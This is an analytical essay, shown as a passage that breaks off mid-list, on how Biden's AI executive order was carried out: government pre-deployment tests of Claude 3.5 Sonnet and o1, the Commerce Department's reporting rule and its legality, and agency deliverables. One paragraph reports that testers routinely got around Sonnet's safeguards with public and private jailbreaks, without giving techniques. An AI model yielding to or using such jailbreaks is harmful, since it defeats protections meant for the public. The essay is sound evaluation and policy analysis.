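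The U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) could not compel a company to hand over a model, so it had to negotiate access. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024. Under these, AISI would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, and would work with the companies on research into measuring and reducing risks. AISI also planned to work with the UK AI Safety Institute to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding, so either company could have stopped cooperating without penalty.

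The order required companies to report their own tests but gave officials no right to test the models themselves. Officials could do that under the voluntary agreements with companies. Openly released models were easier to study because anyone could download them. In October and November 2024, AISI and its British and Singaporean counterparts ran three standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. They knew that some of the benchmarks were probably too easy to distinguish between models, but NIST explained that the exercise was meant to teach them how to test jointly.

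### The first joint tests: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The US and UK institutes first used their early access to test an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the company released on 22 October 2024. They then tested OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. They had limited time with each model and shared their findings with its developer before release. NIST published its report on the Claude model, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, four weeks after its release, and its report on o1, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, 13 days after that model's release. OpenAI mentioned the tests in its own safety report on o1 but left out the results.

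Many of the tests ran the model as an agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. Software gave the model a task, then repeatedly turned its reply into a computer command, ran it in an isolated environment and returned the output, until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. In the hacking challenges, the model had to break into a system and find a hidden string of text. The institutes gave each model ten attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt worked, since a real attacker could also keep trying.

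These are the main scores, with each model set against the best of the older models in the same round of tests:

| Test, and who ran it | Upgraded Sonnet | Best older model | o1 | Best older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, "technical non-expert" level (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, "cybersecurity apprentice" level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
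| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

An apprentice has one to three years of professional experience on the UK institute's scale. In the machine-learning test, 0% means no improvement on the starting model and 100% means matching the best human result.

Most of the differences are too small to mean much. Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 public challenges (32.5%), and the best older model solved 14 (35%). o1 showed the clearest advance, solving 18, including every challenge that any other model solved and three cryptography challenges that no others did. Even so, the standard error on its score was about 8 percentage points. The o1 report also gives conflicting apprentice-level scores for o1, with 46% in its summary and 36% in its detailed results. NIST's post also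 gives 36%.

Scores from different rounds are not comparable. The upgraded Sonnet scored 57% on the machine-learning tasks in the first round but no more than 49% in the second, where it was one of the older models. Its score on the apprentice-level challenges rose from 36% to 46%. These shifts are as large as many of the gaps between models, and changes in the tasks or in the software around the model may explain them.

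For biology, AISI used a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory research and compared the model's scores with those of PhD-level scientists. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that Sonnet did worse than the scientists at cloning workflows, laboratory protocols and reading scientific figures, and about as well at reading tables. With software for handling DNA and protein sequences, it did slightly better than the scientists on sequence questions. Without the software it did much worse than they did, so testing the model alone would have understated what a user could do with it.

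In the second report, also by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), o1 performed about as well as the other models. AISI also rewrote some of the sequence questions so that models had to supply their own answers. Scores generally fell, which suggests that the multiple-choice format had been helping the models. However, many of o1's wrong answers were off by only one, such as 380 when the correct length was 379. None of the questions were directly about biological weapons, and AISI remained uncertain how o1's abilities in biology would translate into real risks. The UK institute did not publish its biology findings for either model.

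The institutes tested safeguards only on Sonnet. They used "jailbreaks", inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. Publicly available jailbreaks worked in most of AISI's tests, and the UK institute, which also had private ones, found it could routinely get around the safeguards. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, treats the biology and safeguard results as evidence of serious shortcomings in AI safety. The safeguard results are stronger evidence of this than the biology results, because they show a protection failing, while skill at sequence questions is useful in any laboratory. Anthropic received the institutes' initial findings before it released the model, and AISI had no power to stop the release.

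Both technical reports warn against taking the results as a sign that a model is safe or fit for release. The institutes had little time, spent much less than paying people to do the same tasks would have cost, and expected users to discover better techniques later. For the o1 tests, OpenAI had also supplied an early version that lacked some of the planned safeguards and had trouble using software tools. The institutes adapted their own software to compensate, but a better version might have scored higher. The UK institute concluded that it could not estimate the upper limit of o1's hacking abilities.

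### Did the reporting duty discourage testing?

The order required companies to report the results of every relevant test they ran but did not require them to run any, so a company could report less by testing less. A company that found its model helped people make biological weapons had to report the result, which officials might then use to argue for stricter rules, while a competitor that had not tested for this had nothing to disclose. The order did not correct this problem, since companies did not have to say which subjects they had left untested or why.

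The incentive to avoid testing was probably weak for the leading developers. The order set no penalty for a bad result, so companies gained little by avoiding one, and several had already promised the White House in July 2023 to test their models before release. In its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, Anthropic reports testing for biological, cyber and autonomy risks under its own safety policy and letting two governments test the upgraded Sonnet. But a company could abandon its promises or its policy at any time, and a new developer might never have made any. The order slightly discouraged such companies from testing and gave them no reason to do it.

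The best reply to this criticism is that reporting had to come first because there were no agreed tests to require. More than a year after Biden signed the order, AISI still described its findings as preliminary and the methods for measuring misuse risk as immature. A compulsory test written in October 2023 might have forced companies to spend time on a poor measure of danger. NIST could have learned from reports on companies' existing tests which ones were informative, and section 4.1(a) was meant to promote consensus standards.

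The order's text gives only limited support for expecting compulsory standards to follow. In section 4.3, Biden told officials to take steps to make AI security guidelines at least partly mandatory for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. He included no such instruction for model testing. Companies might even have had to report less once NIST finished its guidance, because the duty would then have covered tests "based on guidance developed by NIST" instead of "any" tests on the four subjects. Read literally, this would have let a company withhold its results by using its own testing methods.

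The lack of agreed tests was a good reason for not requiring particular tests in 2023, but it does not explain why companies could omit a subject without comment. Biden could have required each company to state whether it had tested its model on each of the four subjects and, if not, why. That would have needed no agreed testing method and would have relied on the same power to demand information as the rest of the reporting duty.

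## How was the reporting duty put into force, and was it lawful?

The Commerce Department sent AI developers one compulsory survey in January 2024 and proposed a rule for regular reports that September. It never finalized the rule, so the continuous reporting that Biden had ordered did not begin. No court is known to have ruled on whether the department had the power to require reporting.

### From the deadline to the proposed rule

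Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce, Gina Raimondo, until Sunday 28 January 2024 to require the reports. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later wrote in the Federal Register that it had issued a mandatory survey on 26 January to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. Reuters reported on 29 January that the department had yet to send it. BIS's date is probably right, since the agency was describing its own action in an official notice. Both accounts could be true if BIS approved the survey on Friday and sent it the following week.

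BIS could act within 90 days without a new rule because it already had regulations for industrial base surveys, the compulsory questionnaires it sends to companies under the DPA. It also had standing OMB approval to collect information this way. It needed that approval because the Paperwork Reduction Act protects anyone who ignores a federal questionnaire that lacks a valid OMB number.

But a survey records the state of an industry only at the time companies answer it. A company that first planned a large model in March 2024 would not have had to report it unless BIS sent the company a new questionnaire. Biden had told the department to collect information "on an ongoing basis", so BIS wanted a regulation with fixed reporting dates.

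BIS published its proposal on 11 September 2024, 317 days after Biden signed the order and 131 days before his term ended. The public had until 11 October to comment. In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, Bullock (2024), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, expected BIS to adopt an amended version soon and wrote that the requirements were "here to stay" unless the next administration changed course. BIS did not publish a final rule in the 101 days between the close of comments and Trump's revocation of the order.

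### How quarterly reporting would have worked

The proposal covered US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (including their foreign branches) and anyone located in the United States. A university that trained a large enough model would have had to report, because the proposal was not limited to businesses. It did not cover a foreign company that trained its model abroad, even if the company sold the model to Americans.

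| Step | What the developer or cluster owner would do | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Email BIS about any training run or cluster above the thresholds that it planned in the next six months | By 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October |
| Questions | Answer BIS's detailed questions | 30 calendar days |
| Correction | Complete an incomplete notification or answer | 14 calendar days |
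| Clarification | Answer follow-up questions | 7 calendar days, or longer if BIS agreed |
| Nothing to report | Confirm this on each quarterly date | Seven quarters in a row |

A company planning to start a large training run in September would have had to tell BIS by 15 April, because that notification covered plans up to 15 October. If BIS sent its questions on 1 May, the answers would have been due on 31 May, about three months before training began. The company would have reported the run again in July, with any change of plan. BIS could have used the time before training to ask how the company meant to protect the model from theft.

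BIS had to ask about the training, security and test results listed in Biden's order, and for other information about safety or national security risks. Its questions "may not be limited to" those subjects. Bullock saw this as one of the proposal's main strengths because officials could change their questions as the technology changed. It also meant companies could not know in advance what they would have to disclose.

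Bullock describes comments from two developers, both of which asked for changes to the details. Anthropic wanted reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer, clearer definitions and secure handling of the answers. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security and to use it only to ensure that safe and reliable AI remained available. BIS had invited comments on the quarterly schedule and on how to store the data, which it called extremely sensitive.

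Under the draft regulation, a company that stopped training large models had to confirm for seven consecutive quarters, or 21 months, that it had nothing to report before it could leave the system. If its last notification had been on 15 April 2025, its final confirmation would have been due on 15 January 2027. In its explanation, BIS described these confirmations as reports of no "additions, updates, or changes", but the draft regulation required the company to have no reportable activities at all.

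The draft's wording left two other possible gaps. BIS wrote in its explanation that companies would report both their plans and what they had done in the past quarter, but the clause on the contents of notifications mentioned only plans. A run that a company decided on and finished between two reporting dates might have gone unreported. The draft also applied to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a large cluster, while Biden's order covered anyone who possessed one. Read literally, the draft left out a company that already owned its cluster and did not expand it. BIS could have corrected both points in a final rule.

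BIS estimated that the reporting would take 5,000 hours of work a year in total, and thought that at most 15 companies were above the thresholds. That comes to about 333 hours per company, or roughly eight weeks' work for one employee. Companies that had answered the January survey would have had to report only what had changed since.

The fine for refusing was also small for these companies. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) puts the maximum fine under the DPA at $10,000, less than 0.02 percent of the $70 million that a reportable training run might cost. The DPA also allows up to a year in prison for a wilful refusal, which executives would probably have taken more seriously.

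### Who answered the survey

BIS did not name the companies that received the January survey or say how many there were. In September it referred to companies that had "already submitted complete information", so at least some seem to have answered. Its estimate of zero to 15 companies doesn't show how many were surveyed, because it covered those above the thresholds in September, while the survey also went to companies that planned to exceed them. Zero is a strange lower limit, since BIS had already surveyed the industry. It may have kept the range vague to protect the respondents.

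In July 2024, Aaron Holmes requested the companies' reports under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records. *AI disclosures* (Holmes, 2024) lists Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic as likely respondents, but this does not show that any of them had reported. Holmes sent the request to NIST, although BIS had run the survey. NIST replied in writing, but no company's report is known to have become public as a result.

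A request to BIS would probably have failed too. Section 705 of the DPA forbids officials to publish or disclose the information they collect unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. The Freedom of Information Act exempts records that another statute protects in this way. The secrecy made companies more willing to answer candidly, but it prevented outsiders from checking whether the survey had produced anything useful.

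### The rule proposed for cloud providers

On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a separate rule for US companies that rent out computing power. A provider would have had to report within 15 days of learning that a foreign customer was using its machines to train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The department's examples included finding software vulnerabilities and writing messages that trick people into giving up passwords. Providers would also have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make sure their foreign resellers did the same.

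On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, Trump ordered the department to propose the identity checks. Biden later added the reports on AI training. Comments on the combined proposal closed on 29 April 2024. The department had not made it final when Biden left office, but the order required the department only to "propose" the rules.

The legal basis was IEEPA, which requires the President to first declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. Barack Obama had declared one over foreign cyberattacks in 2015, and his successors had renewed it. IEEPA lets the President regulate transactions in property in which a foreign person has an interest, and expressly lets him require records and reports on those transactions. A foreign company's contract for computing power fits this description fairly well.

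The proposal's link to the emergency was less secure. Most foreign customers who train large models are not hackers, and the proposal covered models because of what someone could do with them. The department could reply that it needed reports on ordinary customers to find the dangerous ones. IEEPA also bars the President from regulating the exchange of "informational materials". Courts relied on that limit in 2020 when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok. A provider might have argued that a trained model qualifies as such material, although the proposal required a report about the training and did not stop the customer from taking the model abroad.

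The Supreme Court has since read IEEPA more narrowly than Presidents have, holding in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) that the power to regulate imports under the Act does not include a power to impose tariffs. The decision rested on the fact that Congress had not mentioned tariffs in the Act. Congress did mention reports, so the decision would have helped opponents of the cloud rule only a little.

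### What the Defense Production Act allows

Biden could not use IEEPA for domestic developers, since an American company can train a model on its own machines without involving any foreign property. He relied instead on section 705 of the DPA (50 U.S.C. 4555(a)). It lets the President obtain information from any person, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as may be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to enforce or administer the Act. This includes information for "industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base" to support the national defence.

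Congress gave this power to the President. Obama delegated it to the Commerce Department in Executive Order 13603 of 2012, and the department delegated it to BIS. BIS could therefore send industrial base surveys before Biden signed Order 14110. His order directed the agency to use the power for a new purpose, which had to fall within the DPA.

The duty's legality then depends on what counts as national defence under the DPA. The definition covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and directly related activities. Congress later amended it to include emergency preparedness and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service. AI isn't listed, so BIS had to show that information about AI models would help the government administer a statute about the industries that supply the country's defence.

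### BIS's case that defence industry needs the information

BIS first argued that AI was becoming part of military products such as aircraft, tanks, satellites and radar used for intelligence, and cybersecurity software. It said that large general-purpose models could improve these products further, and that other countries were trying to build such models into their own defences. The US defence industry would therefore need access to good models to stay competitive, and BIS noted that the DPA treats international competitiveness as part of the industry's ability to support defence.

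From there BIS argued for each kind of information:

- The government needed to know how many companies were developing large models, or had the hardware to do so, in order to decide whether to stimulate production.
- It needed information about training and testing because an unreliable model in a weapon could cause fatal accidents.
- It needed to know about cybersecurity because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model that the military relied on.
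- It needed the results of tests for dangerous abilities so that the defence industry could prepare for adversaries who used such models to develop weapons.

The argument is strongest for reporting the number of developers and the size of their clusters. Industrial base surveys normally cover the number of suppliers and their capacity, and a government that might need to buy a product has an obvious reason to ask who can make it.

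The justification is weaker on present military use. BIS's evidence was mainly announcements from companies that sell the technology, such as Shield AI's account of test flights by an AI pilot. These show that AI was in military equipment, but BIS did not claim that the products contained models near the reporting threshold. It wrote only that such models "could" make military products better. The justification therefore rested on a forecast, though that may still be enough under the DPA, which is about preparing for future needs.

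The tests for biological weapons are furthest from the ordinary meaning of defence supply. A model's ability to help someone make a pathogen has little to do with whether a manufacturer can safely put the model in a tank. BIS answered that the results would show whether the government should invest in countermeasures. It might have done better to rely directly on homeland security, which the definition names and which plainly includes biological attacks by terrorists. BIS also did not quote the sentence on critical infrastructure, which would have supported the questions about software vulnerabilities.

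### A supply statute used for safety

The most common legal complaint was that Biden had used a wartime production law to regulate AI safety. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, told BIS that the DPA is an emergency statute that the government should not use outside emergencies for purposes not directly related to defence production. Several prominent Republicans had made similar objections soon after Biden signed the order.

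Section 705 does not mention an emergency, which counts against the critics who said one was needed. A bill that the House Committee on Financial Services approved 41 to 0 in April 2026, the DPA Modernization Act, would add an emergency condition to a different power in the Defense Production Act. Under the bill, the government could make companies put its contracts first only in declared emergencies and disasters. The Congressional Research Service lists no such limit among the bill's changes to the information power. An unpassed bill is only weak evidence of what a 1950 statute means, but this one suggests that legislators who want an emergency condition think they have to write one.

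Bullock finds the complaint politically understandable but legally unsound. The worry dates back to at least 1992, when, as he notes, George H. W. Bush said that using section 705 in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who own and work in American businesses. Bush's remark offers little support for the legal argument, since he seems to have been objecting to a use that he thought the statute permitted. James Baker, a former federal judge, predicted in 2021 that using section 705 to question AI companies would cause controversy, but he also thought the authority was strong.

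Presidents of both parties have used other parts of the DPA for purposes well beyond weapons, such as supplying California with natural gas during its energy crisis of 2000 and 2001 and blocking Chinese purchases of American semiconductor companies. The practice has continued under Trump. *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (Livingston and Cohn, Roll Call, 2026) describes $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, up to $50 million for power transmission in Virginia and West Virginia, and plans to expand an oil refinery in Texas. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) criticises administrations of both parties for subsidising favoured industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense".

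These examples support BIS's position less than they seem to. The statutory definition includes energy production, so a pipeline is an easier case than an AI safety test. The funding also comes from a different part of the Act, which requires the President to determine first that the product is essential to national defence. And a President's broad reading of a statute is not necessarily correct, particularly if nobody has challenged it in court. But the examples do show that a court ruling limiting the DPA to military production would disrupt far more than a survey of AI companies.

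Past surveys are closer precedents. BIS has long used section 705 to question companies about their products, finances, research and supply chains, and in 1994 it assessed the AI industry itself. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried a Pentagon announcement that BIS would survey about 500 manufacturing entities on the obstacles to 3D printing in defence production. That is many times the number of companies BIS expected to report on AI.

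The January 2024 survey resembled these earlier ones in that BIS sent it to selected companies and asked for information once. The proposed rule would have required companies to keep reporting on AI indefinitely, in answer to questions that might change every quarter, whereas earlier assessments ended with a document about the state of an industry. Bullock replies that section 705 contains no time limit. The section also lets the President require "reports and the keeping of such records", which sounds more like a continuing duty than a single questionnaire. BIS probably had the better argument here, though its case was stronger for the survey than for the rule.

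### Major questions and judicial deference

Opponents could also have relied on two recent changes in how the Supreme Court reviews agencies. One is the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a case about limits on power plant emissions, the Court held that an agency claiming power over a matter of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress, not just a plausible reading of a broadly worded statute. The Court is especially suspicious when an agency finds a major new power in an old law.

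Some of that applies to the reporting duty. The DPA dates from 1950, nobody had used section 705 to monitor the safety of a technology, and Congress was debating AI laws without passing one. If BIS was right, a President could demand continuous reports from almost any industry by explaining how its products might matter to defence.

But the doctrine depends on what the agency proposes to do as well as on the importance of the subject. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Court struck down a plan to cancel about $430 billion of student debt. BIS, by contrast, was proposing to require reports from a handful of very large companies, and Congress had explicitly given the President a power to demand information. A duty to obtain a licence before training a model would have been much easier to challenge. An opponent could still argue that reports were a first step towards such controls, but a court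 would normally wait until an agency tried to impose them.

The other change came in June 2024, between the survey and the proposed rule, when the Supreme Court ended the *Chevron* doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Under that doctrine, which dated from 1984, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now have to decide for themselves what a statute means. If a court had thought the best reading of "national defense" excluded AI safety testing, BIS could not have won by showing that its own reading was reasonable.

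*Loper Bright* would have weakened a vaguer claim more than this one. The Court recognised that Congress sometimes deliberately leaves a decision to the executive, and gave "appropriate" as an example of a word that does so. Section 705 uses that word and adds "in his discretion". A judge would have had to determine the limits of the power without deferring to BIS, and then allow the agency considerable freedom within them. The dispute would have been over whether the information served the administration of the DPA at all, and BIS's argument about biological tests was most vulnerable on that point.

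### Compelled disclosure

Even if the DPA authorised the reports, a company could have objected under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. One week before BIS published its proposal, a federal appeals court ruled in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and dealt with hate speech, extremism and disinformation. Those reports, like those BIS proposed, went to the government, so AI developers could have modelled a challenge on the case.

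California was asking companies for their views on politically contested categories and intended to publish the answers. BIS, by contrast, wanted mostly technical facts, such as who held the model weights and whether a test had found a vulnerability, and had to keep them confidential. Governments routinely require factual reports of this kind from banks, drug makers and airlines. The legal risk would have grown if BIS had used its freedom to add questions to ask, for example, what political opinions a chatbot should express.

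The Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, was a smaller obstacle. Since *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), courts have generally upheld an agency's demand for company information if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. The specific questions in Biden's order would probably have met this standard. The category of "other information" was vaguer, but BIS would have had to turn it into actual questions before a company could refuse to answer.

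### Why no court decided

Only a party injured by the rule could sue, which here meant one of the few companies that had to report. Bullock pointed out in October 2024 that none of the leading developers had objected in principle. They had already voluntarily promised the government similar information, and fighting a modest reporting duty might have damaged their relations with officials and the public. Advocacy groups that objected could comment on the proposal, but the duty did not apply to them.

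The timing also protected BIS, because courts review final agency actions and a proposed rule is not final. The January survey was binding, but a company would have had to refuse it or sue to bring it before a court, and none is known to have done either. Trump then revoked the order, which removed the reason for the rule before anyone could challenge it.

On the arguments alone, the survey was probably lawful. The proposed rule would also have had a good chance in court, though its questions about dangerous abilities and BIS's freedom to add new questions would have been most at risk. The rule would have worked very differently from earlier surveys, and the present Supreme Court readily reads old statutes narrowly when a President finds a new use for them. Bullock, who thinks it hard to make even a reasonable case against the rule's legality, underrates both points.

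### A power with an expiry date

The reporting duty was also vulnerable to a lapse in the DPA. Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and the information power is not among the four sections that the Congressional Research Service lists as permanent. Congress has renewed parts of the Act at least 53 times since 1950, usually without a gap, but the Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October 2025.

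The second lapse ended in November 2025, when Congress moved the expiry date from 30 September 2025 to 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Congress extended it again in December, to 30 September 2026, according to the paper's 2026 edition. If BIS had finalized its rule and Trump had kept it, the companies' October 2025 notifications would have been due while the legal authority for them had lapsed.

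A third extension followed in September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the DPA's expiry to 11 December 2026 as part of a stopgap funding law. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the Senate passed the stopgap by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, before Trump signed it on 2 September. The extension almost certainly survived into the final law. The version that the House took up, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), has a division with the same title as the committee's text, and the Energy Department was still announcing projects under the DPA in October, after the earlier expiry date had passed.

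The DPA Modernization Act would extend the expiring powers to 30 September 2031 and raise the maximum fine for withholding information to $100,000. It would also add public health emergencies to the definition of national defence, which would make it easier to justify questions about biological risks. In June 2026 its supporters drafted a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, 2026). As of mid-August, the bill had no Senate counterpart. Unless Congress passes it or another extension, the President's power to demand information under section 705 will expire on 11 December 2026.

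## What did federal agencies deliver on the rest of the order?

The White House said federal agencies met every deadline in the order's first year. Stanford researchers confirmed most of the claims the White House had made by April 2024 but did not check the later ones. Many of the completed tasks produced only a report, a plan or a committee, and several measures that would have affected people outside government had not taken effect when Trump revoked the order.

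### How many tasks there were

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI) made the most detailed count of the order's requirements, listing 150 in a tracker. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) reports that 42 of them had no deadline and that 21 concerned hiring and keeping AI specialists in government, more than any other subject. The Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, each counted more than 100 actions.

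The totals differ because Biden did not number the order's tasks, so each group counting them had to decide what counted as a single task. Stanford HAI's tracker lists two NIST documents and a testing initiative as one requirement, but lists the public consultation and the report on openly released models separately. It has 30 rows for section 4 of the order, three more than the Congressional Research Service's tables. Three of the 30 had no fixed deadline, which may explain the difference.

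### What the White House claimed and what others could confirm

The White House published a fact sheet at each milestone. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) compared the first fact sheet with public evidence, and its *Tracking the U.S. AI Executive Order* did the same for a later one.

| Milestone | White House claim | What Stanford HAI found |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days (January 2024) | All tasks due were complete (21 by Stanford's count) | 11 implemented, 8 in progress, 2 unconfirmed |
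| 180 days (April 2024) | All tasks due so far were complete (69 by Stanford's count) | 49 implemented, 11 in progress, 9 unconfirmed |
| 270 days (July 2024) | All tasks due so far were complete | Not checked |
| One year (October 2024) | All tasks due so far were complete, more than 100 in total | Not checked |

The one-year claim covered only part of the order. Stanford's percentages imply that about 102 of the 150 tasks were due in the first year, so almost a third either had no deadline or were due later.

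Stanford HAI called a task implemented only if it found public evidence other than the White House fact sheets, so an agency could have done the work without getting credit. For example, the State Department had to consider updating the list of skills that oblige some exchange visitors to return home for two years. Stanford HAI found no evidence that it had done so by May 2024, but the department published a new list that December.

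Some disagreements were about what counted as finished. The White House marked the reporting duty on AI developers complete in January 2024, after the first survey, while Stanford HAI marked it in progress because Biden had ordered continuous reporting. The order also required the Defense Department to commission a study of AI and biological risks from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The White House reported that the department had signed the contract, but the study did not appear until March 2025, after Trump had revoked the order.

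GAO had better access because it could examine agencies' documents and interview officials. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit published in September, rated all 13 of the management and hiring tasks it examined as fully implemented. GAO had chosen only tasks with clear deliverables, so the perfect score is little evidence of how agencies did on the vaguer ones. It also did not lower ratings for missed deadlines. The General Services Administration issued a framework for approving new cloud technologies on 27 June 2024, about five months late, and GAO still rated that task fully implemented. Another of the 13 tasks required a board only to "consider" giving priority to AI projects.

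### The main products

| Task | Agency | Deadline | Product | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance on agencies' use of AI | OMB | 28 March 2024 | Memorandum M-24-10 | 28 March 2024 | Binding on agencies |
| Rules for buying AI | OMB | 24 September 2024 | Memorandum M-24-18 | 24 September 2024 | Binding on agencies, and on suppliers only through contracts |
| Assessment of AI risks to infrastructure | Nine agencies | 28 January 2024 | 17 assessments, not published | January 2024 | None |
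| Infrastructure safety guidelines | Homeland Security | 27 April 2024 | Guidelines for owners and operators | Late April 2024 | Voluntary |
| Infrastructure advisory board | Homeland Security | None | AI Safety and Security Board | 26 April 2024 | Advisory |
| Steps to make the guidelines mandatory | National security adviser and OMB | 22 December 2024 | None known | – | – |
| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | White House science office | 27 April 2024 | Screening framework | 29 April 2024 | Voluntary for suppliers, with a purchasing condition for grant recipients |
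| Report on open-weight models | Commerce | 26 July 2024 | Report with recommendations | 30 July 2024 | None |
| Research computing pilot | National Science Foundation | 28 January 2024 | National AI Research Resource pilot | 24 January 2024 | A programme, with no duties on outsiders |

The 27 April deadline was a Saturday, and the science office published its framework the following Monday. The Commerce Department's report on open-weight models came out four days after its deadline, but the order required the department only to submit the report to the President by then.

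### Infrastructure: assessments, guidelines and no mandate

Section 4.3 of the order laid out a path to binding rules for critical infrastructure. Agencies would first assess the risks, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would then write guidelines, and officials would finally take steps to make at least some of them mandatory.

Nine agencies sent DHS 17 assessments. In December 2024, GAO's second *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) report compared them with six basic activities of risk assessment and found that none covered all six. Every assessment listed uses of AI, and 16 proposed ways to reduce the risks. But only one estimated how likely any of the harms were, and none combined likelihood with severity to measure risk. Without that measure, an agency could not tell whether a rare failure that blacks out a city was a greater risk than a common one that delays repairs. Ten assessments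 did not match any remedies to particular risks.

The agencies told GAO that 90 days had been too short and that they had little data on how their sectors used AI. DHS was partly to blame for the gaps in their assessments, because it had left the likelihood of risks out of its template. The agencies had submitted their assessments, as the White House said, but the assessments were incomplete and DHS then had to base its guidelines on them.

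DHS issued the guidelines in late April 2024 and announced the AI Safety and Security Board at about the same time. The board's 22 members included technology executives, infrastructure operators, public officials and civil-rights leaders. In November, DHS published a framework dividing responsibility among five groups, including cloud providers, AI developers and infrastructure owners. Federal News Network's *DHS unveils 'practical' AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure* reports that the framework was voluntary and that Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas left it to companies to adopt.

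Section 4.3(a)(iv) gave the national security adviser and the director of OMB 240 days after DHS completed the guidelines to coordinate agencies' work to "develop and take steps" to mandate them, in whole or in part. The order required only work towards a mandate by that deadline, which Stanford HAI calculated as 22 December 2024, 29 days before Biden left office.

No mandate is known to have resulted. Stanford HAI's tracker has no entry for the task's status, but this is weak evidence because the researchers stopped updating it in June. The stronger evidence is that DHS was still issuing voluntary guidance five weeks before the deadline, and that GAO described the guidelines on 18 December as something owners and operators "can follow". Officials may have done preparatory work in private, but no agency is known to have proposed a rule based on the guidelines.

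The schedule made a final rule almost impossible. Guidelines and coordination could take 420 of the 448 days between Biden signing the order and leaving office, leaving four weeks for a process that usually takes more than a year. Each regulator would also have needed statutory authority. In March 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency had tried to make states check the cybersecurity of water systems by reinterpreting its existing rules. Three states sued, a federal appeals court suspended the requirement, and the agency withdrew it that October. The order also did not bind the independent agencies that regulate nuclear plants and interstate electricity.

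### M-24-10 and the government's own AI

The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI by September 2021. More than two years after that deadline, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) noted that there was still no government-wide guidance on buying and using AI. OMB's director issued M-24-10 on 28 March 2024, the exact day of the order's deadline (Young (2024), *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*). Although the statute had more lasting legal force, the order led OMB to issue the guidance, probably because the White House was checking progress.

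The memorandum gave each agency 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer, who would promote the use of AI and manage its risks. Many agencies appointed their existing chief information or data officer. Agencies also had to publish an annual inventory of their uses of AI, with exceptions for defence and intelligence. The law firm Mintz, in its summary *OMB Issues Guidance to Federal Agencies on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), considers the rules for AI that affects people's rights or safety the most significant part of the memorandum.

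The memorandum treated AI as affecting rights if its output was a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on a particular person or organisation. It treated AI as affecting safety if its output could significantly affect things like human life, the environment or critical infrastructure. OMB listed uses that it presumed to fall into these categories, such as deciding who gets government benefits or controlling the safety functions of a dam.

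Suppose an agency wants to use a model to decide which benefit claims to reject as fraudulent. Before using it, the agency would have to:

- write an impact assessment covering the model's purpose, its expected benefits, its risks and the quality of its data
- test the model in conditions close to real use
- have the model evaluated by an office that had not helped develop it
- check whether the model treats groups differently, reduce any unlawful discrimination, and consult the people affected

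Once the model was in use, the agency would have to keep monitoring it, train the staff who relied on it, and tell the public about it in plain language. It would also have to notify people whose claims the model had helped reject and, where practicable, let them appeal to a human. If the agency could not reduce the risks to an acceptable level, it would have to stop using the model.

Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply these practices to AI they already used, or else stop using it. There were three exceptions:

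- The chief AI officer could determine that a use on OMB's list did not actually meet the definition.
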